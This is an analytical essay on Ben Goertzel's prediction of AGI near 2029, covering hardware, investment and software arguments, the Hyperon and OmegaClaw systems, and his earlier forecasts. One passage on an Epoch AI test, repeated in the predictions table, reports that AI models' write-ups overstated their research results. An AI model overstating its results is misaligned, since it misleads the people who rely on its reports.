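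Rapid software progress makes a date near 2029 much easier to believe than hardware trends alone would. Even if Kurzweil underestimated the brain's computing power, this progress would largely make up for the error. But the sixfold figure measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an ability that some model already has, so it can't be used to predict when researchers will produce a new one.

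### Whether the money will last

Goertzel now says the serious effort he called for in his talks around 2007 has begun. He told Shapira that trillion-dollar companies are working on AGI and governments are making policies for it, though the United States does not yet have a Manhattan Project for AGI. In early 2024, he told the podcaster John Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that researchers outside the mainstream also found it much easier to raise money after ChatGPT.

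Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known in 2005 how hard people would be trying twenty years later. Goertzel replied that the curves already had this "baked in". People invest in a technology only once it has been shown to work in practice, and then they invest much more. They did so throughout the period Kurzweil plotted, so extending the curves assumes that they will continue. Kurzweil's equation supports this reading because it includes a term, N, for the resources devoted to computing.

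This is a good reply, but it means the second premise adds less to the argument. If the 2005 curve already assumed a surge of investment, the surge since ChatGPT confirms that the curve is on track but gives no further reason to expect AGI by 2029. If the surge is larger than the curve assumed, AGI ought to arrive earlier.

The investment could also shrink. Ho and colleagues say slower growth in computing power is one thing that could break the upward trend in what AI can do. If investors lost confidence, companies would probably finish the data centres already under construction but find the next ones harder to pay for.

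A setback would probably not have troubled Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he treated even the Great Depression as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy returned to where it would otherwise have been. But a setback that barely shows on a chart covering a century can last several years, and a delay that long would make a 2026 forecast for 2029 wrong.

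The results of Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the delay if the computing power used for training stopped growing at the end of 2026. On their scale, the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have given about 0.3. Three years of progress at the old rate would therefore take five and a half years, and a milestone due at the end of 2029 would slip to the middle of 2032. That is roughly the late end of the range Goertzel gave Shapira. The real delay might be longer, because researchers would also have fewer machines for experiments.

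A more awkward problem for Goertzel is that, as he told Koetsier, most of the money was going to deep neural networks, the technology behind LLMs. He complained to Shapira that the world was spending its resources on "multiple replicas of ChatGPT". He also thinks the leading companies have no commercial reason to fix some of the weaknesses that keep LLMs from becoming AGI. The world is now trying hard, but by his own account most of that effort is going into an approach that won't be enough. He can reply that the chips are useful for other methods too, but he conceded to Koetsier that engineers have refined today's hardware and software much more for neural networks than for the alternatives he wants to add.

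### Whether the ideas already exist

Goertzel thinks that LLMs need help with reasoning, memory, creativity and continual learning, and that AI researchers have already prototyped methods for all of these. He told Koetsier that logic-based systems date from the 1960s and evolutionary programs, which mutate and recombine earlier solutions, from the 1970s. In his view, they lacked enough data, processing power and people, as neural networks did until recently.

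Goertzel agrees that hardware does not by itself supply the software for AGI. Shapira asked him about the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Goertzel accepted only a weak form of this argument, that AGI needs scale, and denied that scale is sufficient. "You can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems", he said. He cited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose source code had recently become public by accident. He said that it contained 600,000 lines of conventional software as well as the language model.

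However, the answer makes his date harder to defend. If scale were sufficient, he could estimate the date from hardware trends alone. Since he thinks it isn't, the date depends on how long people take to find the right combination, and nobody has a trend to estimate that from. Goertzel told Koetsier that the field has no fully developed theory of general intelligence comparable to aerodynamics, and that even aircraft designers, who have that theory, still test their designs in wind tunnels. Progress by trial and error can be quick, but its timing is very hard to predict.

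The combination also may not work. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* treats Goertzel's approach as viable and the most convincing part of his case, partly because the brain also seems to combine specialised systems. But it says the result could be "a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel", and guesses that AGI is 20 to 30 years away. The number deserves little weight, because it dates from March 2024 and has no calculation behind it, and progress since then has been much faster than it would suggest. The doubt about integration remains, because good components don't guarantee a good system.

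The history of LLMs gives Goertzel some support, because it suggests that once computers are powerful enough, researchers may find a way to use them even if the planned route fails. Kurzweil expected the software to come from copying the brain, but it came from training networks on huge amounts of text, so his date has held up better than his reason for it. Goertzel admitted to Shapira that nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI has gained its abilities.

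### How much of the date each premise carries

Computing power makes AGI by 2029 possible but gives little reason to expect it in that particular year. By most estimates, leading companies can already buy more than enough to match the brain, so raising or lowering the estimate tenfold would hardly change the forecast. Investment has more influence, since a halt in the growth of computing power would delay AGI by perhaps two or three years. The third premise, about software, matters most because a mistake there could move the date by decades. It is also the least supported by measurement. Kurzweil reached 2029 by allowing about six years for software after the hardware arrived, and Goertzel has adopted that date but expects the software to come from a different source.

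A direct measurement of what AI can do would be a better basis for a date. Ho and colleagues extended their trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to October 2028, a little before the 2029 date that Goertzel gave Shapira. They estimated that AI would then be able to do tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive and warned that benchmarks often lack realism and favour subjects such as mathematics. Still, the trend is fairly strong evidence for extremely capable systems by Goertzel's date. It is weaker evidence for human-level AGI, since a system might finish a 17-week programming project and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job by doing it.

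## What he says language models lack, and the system he is building

Goertzel expects LLMs to become one part of an AGI, not its core. He told Shapira that LLMs on their own do not tie their reasoning to observed reality, lack several kinds of memory, stop learning after release, and show little creativity. His team is building Hyperon, a software framework meant to fill these gaps by combining methods AI researchers have already tried.

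### Grounding and memory

An LLM learns which words tend to follow which others, and it never has to compare a sentence with the thing the sentence describes. Goertzel thinks this is partly why models hallucinate, stating false things as confidently as true ones. According to TechRadar, he believes LLMs are far behind a one-year-old child in the basics of open-ended thinking.

AAAI (2025), a report by 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains why reading may not be enough. Writers leave out the common sense that they assume their readers share. A system that only observes usually learns which things occur together, while one that can act can test whether one causes the other. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. The report's chapter on robotics adds that a body is sufficient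 but not strictly necessary for learning causes this way. An LLM that can run programs and read the results also acts and observes the effects, though only inside a computer.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), the project's technical overview, includes an example from Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main developers. Someone asks an LLM to play chess, and the best it can do is pass the game to MuZero, a specialised game-playing program. The person then asks it to play on two boards at once and to move the same type of piece on both. The LLM can't coordinate the two games because it has no representation of either board and can't access MuZero's workings. Potapov concluded that an AGI needs one shared representation of language, the boards and its own plans. A current AI agent could probably write a short program to keep track of both boards, but the example shows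 what Hyperon's designers think LLMs lack.

Goertzel criticizes LLMs on three kinds of memory: episodic memory, which records what has happened to the system; long-term declarative memory, which holds the facts it has picked up; and working memory, which holds what it needs during a task. As AAAI explains, an LLM rebuilds what it learned in training from information spread across the network rather than looking it up, so it can produce a plausible reference to a book that doesn't exist. Beyond its training, it can use only the text it is given. If a project runs for a year, other software has to save the important parts and put them back into that text when needed.

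Companies now sell this kind of memory. Goertzel acknowledged to Shapira that Claude and OpenAI's products can carry things over from one session to another, though he found them "a little flaky". Such systems typically search a store of saved text and give the LLM whatever seems relevant, so a bad search produces a bad answer. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on unfamiliar games when it had only its own notes to rely on, which suggests that working memory was still a real weakness in September 2026. Its improvement with OpenAI's adapter suggests that ordinary engineering can fix much of that weakness.

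### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning new things while in use, without a separate training phase and without losing old skills. People do this all the time. An LLM's developers train it, fix its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and release it. After that, the model can adapt to examples within a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. But its weights stay the same, so it doesn't carry what it learned into the next conversation.

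The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, and training on something new changes those weights without protecting what it learned before. The problem appears even in a toy model that multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results.

- **Old task:** for the inputs 1 and 1, the answer should be 2. Weights of 1 and 1 give the right answer.
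- **New task:** for the inputs 1 and 0, the answer should be 0. The model answers 1, so training lowers the first weight until it reaches 0. The second weight doesn't change, because it had no effect on the error.

The weights are now 0 and 1. The model gets the new task right, but it answers 1 on the old task instead of 2. Weights of 0 and 2 would have handled both tasks. Training on the new task alone can't find them, because none of its examples test the old one.

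Developers can avoid this by mixing old and new examples in the same training run, but they must then repeat much of the old material whenever they add something. They have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. One model serves millions of people, so a change that suits one customer could worsen the results for another, and safety tests apply only to the weights the testers examined.

Goertzel thinks this arrangement is wrong for AGI. In the brain, he told Shapira, learning and using what one has learned are "all tangled up with each other". He doubts that scale will solve the problem and pointed to Richard Sutton's project on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, which he said still shows catastrophic forgetting at a larger scale. He thinks the learning algorithm has to change.

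How much this matters depends on what a worker needs to learn. A new law clerk can write down how the firm likes its letters, and an LLM with the same notes may do just as well. Cases like this support OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who calls it a detail whether a system stores what it learns in notes or in its network. Notes are a poor substitute for skills that people can't put into words, such as a radiologist's ability to spot a suspicious shadow. A model that reads its notes before every task may also get slower as the notes pile up, whereas a person who has learned a skill gets faster.

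Of the four gaps, this one has the strongest support in the evidence from 2026. Forrester found in September that Astra lost what it had learned when a session ended. Companies have found ways to work around frozen weights, but their flagship models still have them.

### Creativity

Goertzel told Shapira that LLMs recombine their training material "in a shallow way". A plausible reason is that training rewards a network for predicting what people wrote, which favours the typical continuation over the surprising one. He also thinks companies have no commercial reason to fix certain weaknesses, including limited creativity, because they can automate much of the economy without fixing them.

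In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues gave groundbreaking mathematical theorems as an example of what LLMs would struggle to produce. They reported that GPT-4 failed on problems such as finding every sequence of more than two primes in which each is 10 larger than the last. Any three numbers spaced this way include a multiple of 3, and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself, so the only answer is 3, 13, 23. They suspected that GPT-4 was close to solving this problem, but thought that LLMs would get confused when a problem required combining several steps in a non-obvious way.

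Three years later, AI was solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions the year before. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

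Goertzel spoke to Shapira in June, before either proof. He could reply that even a hard proof recombines known techniques, as most human proofs also do. If a recombination that specialists failed to find for 35 years counts as shallow, shallowness no longer distinguishes machines from people.

His better reply is that people had already chosen the questions. Jiayuan Mao, who builds systems combining neural networks with logic, described a higher standard in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* She hopes for AI that invents its own concepts, perhaps ones as useful as π or mass. Proving a conjecture from 1991 doesn't require inventing concepts, although the proof may contain new ideas that matter elsewhere. So the evidence from mathematics refutes the claim that AI can't produce groundbreaking theorems, but not the claim that it rarely finds new questions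 worth asking.

A test outside mathematics gave Goertzel's view much more support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Their write-ups also overstated the results.

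This might reflect a lack of creativity, but at least part of the difficulty must lie in carrying out the research: choosing experiments, reading noisy results and knowing when an idea has failed. In the other half of the test, two newer models already knew of the human method, so they didn't need to invent it, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, while a training experiment may cost a lot and leave the answer unclear. The comparison was also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded, and most human attempts to improve training fail.

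### Between LeCun and the advocates of scaling

Goertzel takes a middle position in a long argument about LLMs. Some people think that larger LLMs with a few additions will become AGI. Yann LeCun disagrees. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, according to *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). Goertzel told Shapira that this view treats LLMs as an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI, and that Gary Marcus largely shares it. Goertzel himself sees an LLM as a "knowledge oracle" that the main part of an AGI would consult.

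LeCun agrees with Goertzel about what language models lack, but not about how to fix it. Goertzel wants to build a neural-symbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit logic or rules. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called such approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The usual worry is that a network learns through small adjustments, each of which slightly raises or lowers its error, whereas a logical statement is either true or false. Some researchers address this by giving statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Sutton also objects to adding symbolic parts, based on his "bitter lesson". Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, considers the dispute a distraction and uses whatever makes her robots better.

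Articles about this argument often cite the survey that accompanied the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder covered the finding under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question was about current AI approaches in general. It was also only about scaling, so a respondent could doubt that larger models would be enough and still expect AGI soon by another route, as Goertzel does.

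The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly one in five were students. Respondents could skip whole topics (only 31% answered the questions on robotics), so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The sample probably also leaned towards scepticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, told AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them.

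Another of the survey's findings is more directly relevant to Hyperon. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8%, or about 160 people, thought symbolic methods would need to be at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning. They answered before March 2025, and AI has since produced proofs that few of them probably expected so soon. The survey shows that Goertzel's doubts about scaling were common among academic researchers at the time, but it is weak evidence that those doubts are correct now.

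### How Hyperon is meant to work

Hyperon is a rewrite of OpenCog, which grew out of an earlier system called Novamente. OpenCog's developers found it hard to use and scale, and when Potapov and a colleague connected it to neural networks, it ran much more slowly than the networks did. The group kept the theory and replaced most of the code.

**The Atomspace.** Hyperon, like OpenCog, keeps its shared knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links, together called atoms. A link can join two nodes, such as "Fritz" and "frog", as in an ordinary network, but it can also point to another link. This lets the system record that Sophia doubts that Fritz is a frog, or that the evidence for it is three years old. Adding a fact doesn't overwrite the others, so this kind of memory avoids catastrophic forgetting.

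**MeTTa.** The team wrote its own programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored as pieces of the Atomspace. A program can therefore examine and rewrite other programs, or itself, just as it edits facts. MeTTa works mainly by matching patterns. Goertzel and colleagues give an example with two rules: anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, and frogs are green. If the Atomspace contains the facts that Fritz croaks and eats flies, MeTTa can infer that Fritz is green. It can also use the rules in reverse to search for something green and find Fritz. If someone asks about Sam, of whom it has no record, it returns the unresolved question of whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than answering "no".

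**Probabilistic logic networks.** Ordinary logic deals in certainties, and most everyday knowledge is uncertain. Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) attach a strength to each link. Let s_AB be the probability that something is a B if it is an A, and let s_B be the share of all things that are Bs. The deduction rule estimates how strongly A implies C from what is known about A and B and about B and C:

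s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC) ÷ (1 − s_B)

Suppose that a nature reserve has 100 animals. Of these, 20 are frogs (s_B = 0.2) and 30 eat flies (s_C = 0.3). Among the green animals, 80% are frogs (s_AB = 0.8), and 90% of frogs eat flies (s_BC = 0.9). The rule estimates the chance that a green animal eats flies:

1. The chance that a green animal is a frog and eats flies is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
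2. Of the 30 animals that eat flies, 18 are frogs, which leaves 12 among the 80 other animals. So 12 ÷ 80 = 0.15 of the animals that aren't frogs eat flies.
3. The chance that a green animal is not a frog but eats flies anyway is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.
4. The total is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.

The rule assumes that once the system knows whether an animal is a frog, the animal's colour provides no further information about its diet. That could easily be false. If all the other green animals are lizards that eat flies, the true figure is 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92. Unlike an LLM, though, the system records every step behind its answer, so a person can find the faulty assumption and correct it.

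Each step is easy to carry out, but it is hard to choose which steps to take. If ten inferences are possible at every stage, there are 10 billion different chains of ten steps, nearly all of them useless. Goertzel and colleagues call this choice the biggest challenge for PLN and for every other logical reasoning system. They plan to have Hyperon solve simple problems, look for patterns in which steps worked, and use those patterns to choose steps in slightly harder problems. They wrote that this needs a lot of data and computing power to succeed.

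**Attention allocation.** Hyperon also narrows the search by prioritizing some atoms over others. Each atom has a number for its short-term importance and another for its long-term importance, which the system treats as currencies. Atoms that help with the current goals earn more and pass some of it to linked atoms. Those above a threshold form the system's working memory, which other processes search first. If this cut the ten possible inferences at each stage to two, only 1,024 chains of ten steps would remain. The developers have to tune the flow of importance, because the system gets stuck on the same atoms if it is too slow and loses focus if it is too fast.

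Hyperon can use **evolutionary program search** for problems that are easier to solve by trial than by deduction. To find a rule that predicts which patients will fall ill again, it could generate many small programs, score each on past cases, keep the best, and vary and combine them. Goertzel's main bet is that methods like this will help one another, which he calls cognitive synergy. When logical inference gets stuck, for example, Hyperon can use program search to look for new patterns in the data and put the results in the Atomspace, where logical inference can use them.

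In this design, an LLM mainly supplies language and common sense. The developers can give it the same interface as the Atomspace, so that a MeTTa program can query it like any other part of the network. Their 2023 overview includes a textbook problem about 100 ferrets on an island with unlimited food, whose numbers grow at a rate of 1.3 a year for ten years. The LLM would recognise that "unlimited" means exponential growth, PLN would set out the steps, and an algebra program would calculate 100 × e¹³, or about 44 million ferrets. The overview conceded that GPT-4 could already solve problems like this by itself.

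The step from English into logic is a likely weak point. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat asked GPT-3, an early LLM, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into the formal language of Cyc, a database of common-sense rules that Lenat had started in 1984. According to Scientific American, the result looked right at first, but the translation had the date touching the object. Current models are far better at formal languages, as their work on computer-checked proofs shows. Everyday concepts are still harder to define than mathematical ones because their rules have so many exceptions. Kaelbling called Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Hyperon is designed to address this by using probabilities and learning most of its rules instead of having people write them, but it has to do this on a far larger scale than the team had tried in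 2023.

### What Hyperon and OmegaClaw have demonstrated

The results in the 2023 overview are small. The team had written a basic inference engine in a few lines of MeTTa and was using it to rebuild PLN. The new version could run some rules backwards, which the old OpenCog never could. Team members had also used the reasoning methods to control simple agents in Minecraft and play Pong. A version of the Atomspace spread over five servers held 300 million atoms, with response times that its designer called encouraging. Potapov wrote that Hyperon would eventually need to hold at least as much information as LLMs take in. Goertzel and colleagues admitted that comparing existing LLMs with the Hyperon they hoped to build wasn't fair.

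By 2026 the most visible product was OmegaClaw, a system for running AI agents. *OmegaClaw Core*, the project's account of its software, describes a system that runs continuously instead of waiting for a user, manages its own goals and records how it reached its conclusions. The core is about 200 lines of MeTTa, and anyone can try it by chatting with an agent called Oma on Telegram. Each agent combines an LLM with a knowledge graph in the Atomspace, which is supposed to give it more lasting memory and a stronger sense of self than an ordinary coding agent.

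Goertzel frankly describes the progress of this work in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post he wrote after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself. Several people at the conference had been asking groups of AI agents to download research papers, including his, and turn them into an AGI. He thinks the idea has promise but that mixing dozens of methods at once would fail, because each needs long adjustment before it works outside a small test.

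He proposes adding one mechanism at a time. A group of OmegaClaw agents would take a method from the research literature, code it, and compare the new version with the old one under the same conditions. They would then keep the method, set it aside or reject it, and move on to the next. People would direct the work and step in when the agents got stuck.

When Goertzel and his colleagues planned this, they found they had no tests for judging the results. They have since designed ten environments, including a maze, a virtual science laboratory and a garden for robots, and they expect the agents to build them. The post describes the tests in detail but includes no scores for OmegaClaw on these or any other benchmarks, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the Atomspace makes the agents any more capable than the LLM inside them. Running the same LLM with and without the Atomspace would test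 this. Goertzel lists comparisons of this kind among the evidence that would count as real progress, and he says a single impressive demonstration is not enough.

He also discusses the possibility, awkward for his method, that general intelligence might appear only when all the parts are in place, so that 20 mechanisms work very well together but any 19 do not. He replies that a good component should improve at least some measurements as soon as it is added, even if the largest gains come later. That seems reasonable for something like memory or planning, but it is harder to apply when a part's value depends on the others. Testing every combination of three mechanisms takes eight versions of the system, and 20 mechanisms would take more than a million.

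Goertzel's forecast depends on this work going quickly. He says the hypothesis that each improvement will speed up the next "remains to be demonstrated", and he lists ways it could fail, including that the mechanisms might not help one another. Coding agents have improved so much that his team can probably try ideas much faster than it could in 2023. But in 2026 the team was still designing the tests to find out whether the ideas work, and the forecast window opens in April 2028.

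### Whether commercial systems make Hyperon unnecessary

Goertzel admits that AI companies no longer rely on LLMs alone. In programming and mathematics, he told Shapira, they put the LLM in a loop with software that checks its work. The LLM writes a program or proof, a code interpreter or proof checker finds the errors, and the LLM tries again. The checking software provides the grounding that the LLM lacks, and separate data stores provide some of the missing memory.

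The effort companies put into these additions supports his diagnosis that LLMs have trouble with grounding and memory. Research on combining neural networks with symbolic methods also supports it. Mao told Scientific American that a pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of objects with 99% accuracy. When she used a network only to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to do the reasoning, the system needed a tenth of the examples for the same accuracy, and reached 92% with a hundredth of them.

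It supports his remedy much less. Mao's system and the commercial ones are hybrids, but none of them needed an Atomspace, and each addition that works removes a reason to rebuild everything around a different core. For example, OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and the version that a computer could check followed a day later. The checker seems to have confirmed a finished argument, so the discovery did not depend on the close integration of logic and neural networks that Hyperon is supposed to provide.

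Goertzel thinks such additions don't go far enough. As Potapov explained in 2023, when an LLM and a tool can only exchange text, neither can use what is going on inside the other. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, similarly thinks it is pointless to attach a logic engine to a neural network without a "conductor" that can manage both in any field of knowledge. If someone built one, he said, "that would be AGI for me". Hyperon is one attempt at a conductor, and an LLM that has learned to use its tools well might turn out to be another.

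The two approaches are already converging. OmegaClaw has an LLM in its loop, and Goertzel writes that his team is gradually moving control from the LLM to the Atomspace, partly so that the system's values don't depend on the LLM. Commercial agents leave control with the LLM and give it more tools. An AGI built either way would contain a language model, a memory and some means of checking its work, and both sides would probably cite it as evidence for their own approach.

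Hyperon would have the most to offer in continual learning, because no commercial addition changes an LLM's frozen weights. But OmegaClaw doesn't appear to change them either. Goertzel describes its agents as storing what they learn in the knowledge graph, which sits outside the LLM much as a commercial memory store does. Unlike a store of saved text, which can only be searched, the graph lets PLN draw new conclusions from what it contains. That could be a large advantage for learning facts and rules, but it would do little for skills that people can't put into words, where frozen weights seem to be the greatest limitation.

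## His earlier forecasts and those of other people

Goertzel has been giving dates for human-level AGI for twenty years. The dates he gave between 2006 and 2009 have passed without it, and most of those he has given since 2023 fall around 2029.

### The dates he has given

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. He counted down to it in later talks, and *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a post by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises one of them. In 2009 the magazine The New Atlantis covered a conference on the subject and reported him saying that he had seven years left.

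In a talk in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) proposed 2020 as a date by which powerful AGI could quite possibly exist if someone made a concerted effort to fund it. He thought his own system at the time, Novamente, might reach that level in five years with enough money and no mishaps. He expected the slower route of copying the human brain to take until about 2040.

After ChatGPT he gave dates more often and dropped the condition about funding. In July 2023 he said on the SuperDataScience podcast, in *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel*, that human-level AGI was three to seven years away. Early the next year he told Koetsier it was three to eight years away, and defined AGI as the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". Al-Sibai reports in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* that he gave the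 same range at a summit in Panama, where he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible.

His next range was three to five years. He gave it in an undated TechRadar interview, *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, which must be from 2024 because it includes a call for developers to apply for grants before 1 December 2024. Anyone who assumes the interview is recent will think he cut his estimate sharply just before he spoke to Wells.

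*Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026), published in January, gave 2027–28 as his best guess for AGI. In May, in his recruiting post for OpenBGI, Goertzel wrote of a "twelve-to-eighteen-month window". He mainly meant the time his organisation has to establish itself before somebody might build AGI, rather than a new, much earlier date for AGI. Near the end of the post he wrote that AGI could emerge "as soon as" 12 to 18 months later and "could easily be" 36 to 48 months away. He does not appear to have given another date since his conversation with Shapira in June.

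| When he spoke | What he forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ten years to a "positive singularity", if people really try | 2016 |
| Early 2007 | AGI by 2020 with a concerted funding effort, or in five years if Novamente got the money and everything went right | 2012 to 2020 |
| 2008 (date of the post) | Nine years to a "positive singularity" | 2017 |
| 2009 | Seven of the ten years left | 2016 |
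| July 2023 | Three to seven years | July 2026 to July 2030 |
| Early 2024 | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | 2027 to 2032 |
| Late 2024 | Three to five years | Late 2027 to late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Best guess 2027–28 | 2027 to 2028 |
| April 2026 | Could arrive within two to three years | April 2028 to April 2029 |
| May 2026 | As soon as 12 to 18 months, or easily 36 to 48 | May to November 2027, or May 2029 to May 2030 |
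| June 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027 to 2032 |

### Whether the date keeps receding

Goertzel's predicted date for AGI has slipped by about one year in the three years since July 2023. The middle of his range was then mid-2028, five years away. He told Shapira 2029, whereas he would have said 2031 if he had kept AGI five years away.

His forecast date seems to have slipped faster within 2026, though not steadily. The midpoint of his January estimate was the start of 2028, and the midpoint of his April window was October 2028. In the May post, his earliest date was May 2027. In June he settled on 2029, a year or more after the January midpoint. He gave no reason for changing his mind at any point, and no event between January and June was an obvious reason for a later date.

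More likely, he has one broad range in mind, from about 2027 to the early 2030s, and quotes whichever part suits the occasion. He gave the early end first when speaking to people he hoped to recruit, and he gave the middle and both ends when Shapira asked him directly about his timeline. If he does have one broad range in mind, he was speaking loosely when he gave Wells a narrow window.

Goertzel's forecasts have been steady, but this supports the 2029 date less than it seems to, because he takes the date largely from Kurzweil. The steadiness would be some evidence for 2029 if he had worked the date out afresh each year, but he is repeating a number he adopted long ago. The range he gave in July 2023 has now begun and runs until July 2030. By his own account in June, there was no AGI yet.

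### "If we really, really try"

Shapira told Goertzel that his old ten-year forecast was about a decade too early. Goertzel replied that the talk's title had included the words "if we really, really try", and that "the species certainly didn't".

Goertzel stated the condition before the ten years were up. His 2007 talk made the date depend on funding, and The New Atlantis noted the caveat in 2009, with seven years left. A conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition is never met, so if this defence works, his early forecasts count neither for nor against him.

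Goertzel's countdown is harder to defend. In 2009 he said seven years were left, but if the ten years begin when people start trying, and people had not started, there were still ten years left. He may have been joking, but he was treating 2016 as a fixed date.

He also never said how much effort would be enough. In the 2007 talk he described Novamente as a spare-time project, about 40% implemented, that had just gained its first three full-time staff. Enough funding for a team like that might have meant a few million dollars a year. By June 2026 he was counting trillion-dollar companies and government policies as the effort he'd had in mind. If that effort began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, ten years of it would end in late 2032, the far end of the range he gave Shapira.

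In March 2009 Goertzel helped survey 21 people at that year's AGI conference in Washington, and *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the results. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, match a third grader, do Nobel-quality science and exceed human intelligence. To find out whether they thought money was holding AGI back, the researchers then asked them to make the estimates again, assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year.

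Most of them thought the money would make little difference. Some said AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and others said huge grants would turn researchers into administrators. Several recalled expensive projects that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme. Goertzel and colleagues pointed out that these people would have received the money, so their doubts were probably sincere.

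AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports median estimates of a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The extra funding moved respondents' dates by only a few years, though because of a typo some of them read $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel later published the results in a journal as *How long until human-level AI?* (2011).

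So a group that had gathered to discuss AGI, and was probably more optimistic than the field as a whole, expected even this milestone more than twenty years after Goertzel's date of 2016. The group also disagreed with his explanation for the delay, but he now looks closer to the truth on that point. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that AI would improve considerably more slowly if computing power stopped growing, and computing power costs a great deal of money. The respondents' median date for the Turing test was also too late if a short test counts, since people have already mistaken GPT models for humans in brief text conversations. However, the surveyors told respondents who asked to think of an hour-long test, and the result is less clear for a test of that length.

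Goertzel's defence is therefore partly fair, because nobody made the effort he asked for, and the effort mattered. Nobody can now find out whether it would have produced AGI by 2016, but that seems very unlikely with the computers of the time, which were thousands of times weaker than today's. In the same 2007 talk, he said that predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and that Microsoft couldn't tell how long its next version of Windows would take.

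### His nine predictions for 2026

Goertzel's January 2026 list is a better test because it covers a single year that is nearly over. The table compares the list with events up to early December.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistants with lasting memory that pursue a user's goals | Products carry information between sessions, unreliably | Partly right |
| 2. AI art with genuine novelty | He gave no way of telling novelty from remixing | Too vague |
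| 3. Business analysis reliable enough to act on | Leading models still overstated their results in at least one careful test | Not shown |
| 4. Contributions to long-unsolved problems in mathematics | AI proved the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis | Right |
| 5. Long, coherent animation | Anyone can pass the eight-second limit he named by joining clips, and "artfully" is a matter of taste | Too vague |
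| 6. Agents that genuinely help to run organisations | Almost any scheduling or planning tool could qualify | Too vague |
| 7. Humanoid robots that cope with homes and offices | He promised "substantial steps forward" but no success rate | Too vague |
| 8. Better translation for languages with little presence online | He promised "real progress" but named no language or measure | Too vague |
| 9. AGI "possible, not probable" in 2026 | No system that he has accepted as AGI | Consistent, but hard to get wrong |

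Mathematics was his clear success. He expected AI to contribute to problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, "possibly" including the Clay Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. The seven include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the latter in September. He had expected progress on such questions, and AI produced a complete proof. Because he said "possibly", he would have been right even without the Millennium problems, but he still deserves credit for naming them. He had also revised his expectations in time, since in 2023 he and his colleagues had given groundbreaking theorems as an example of what LLMs would struggle to produce.

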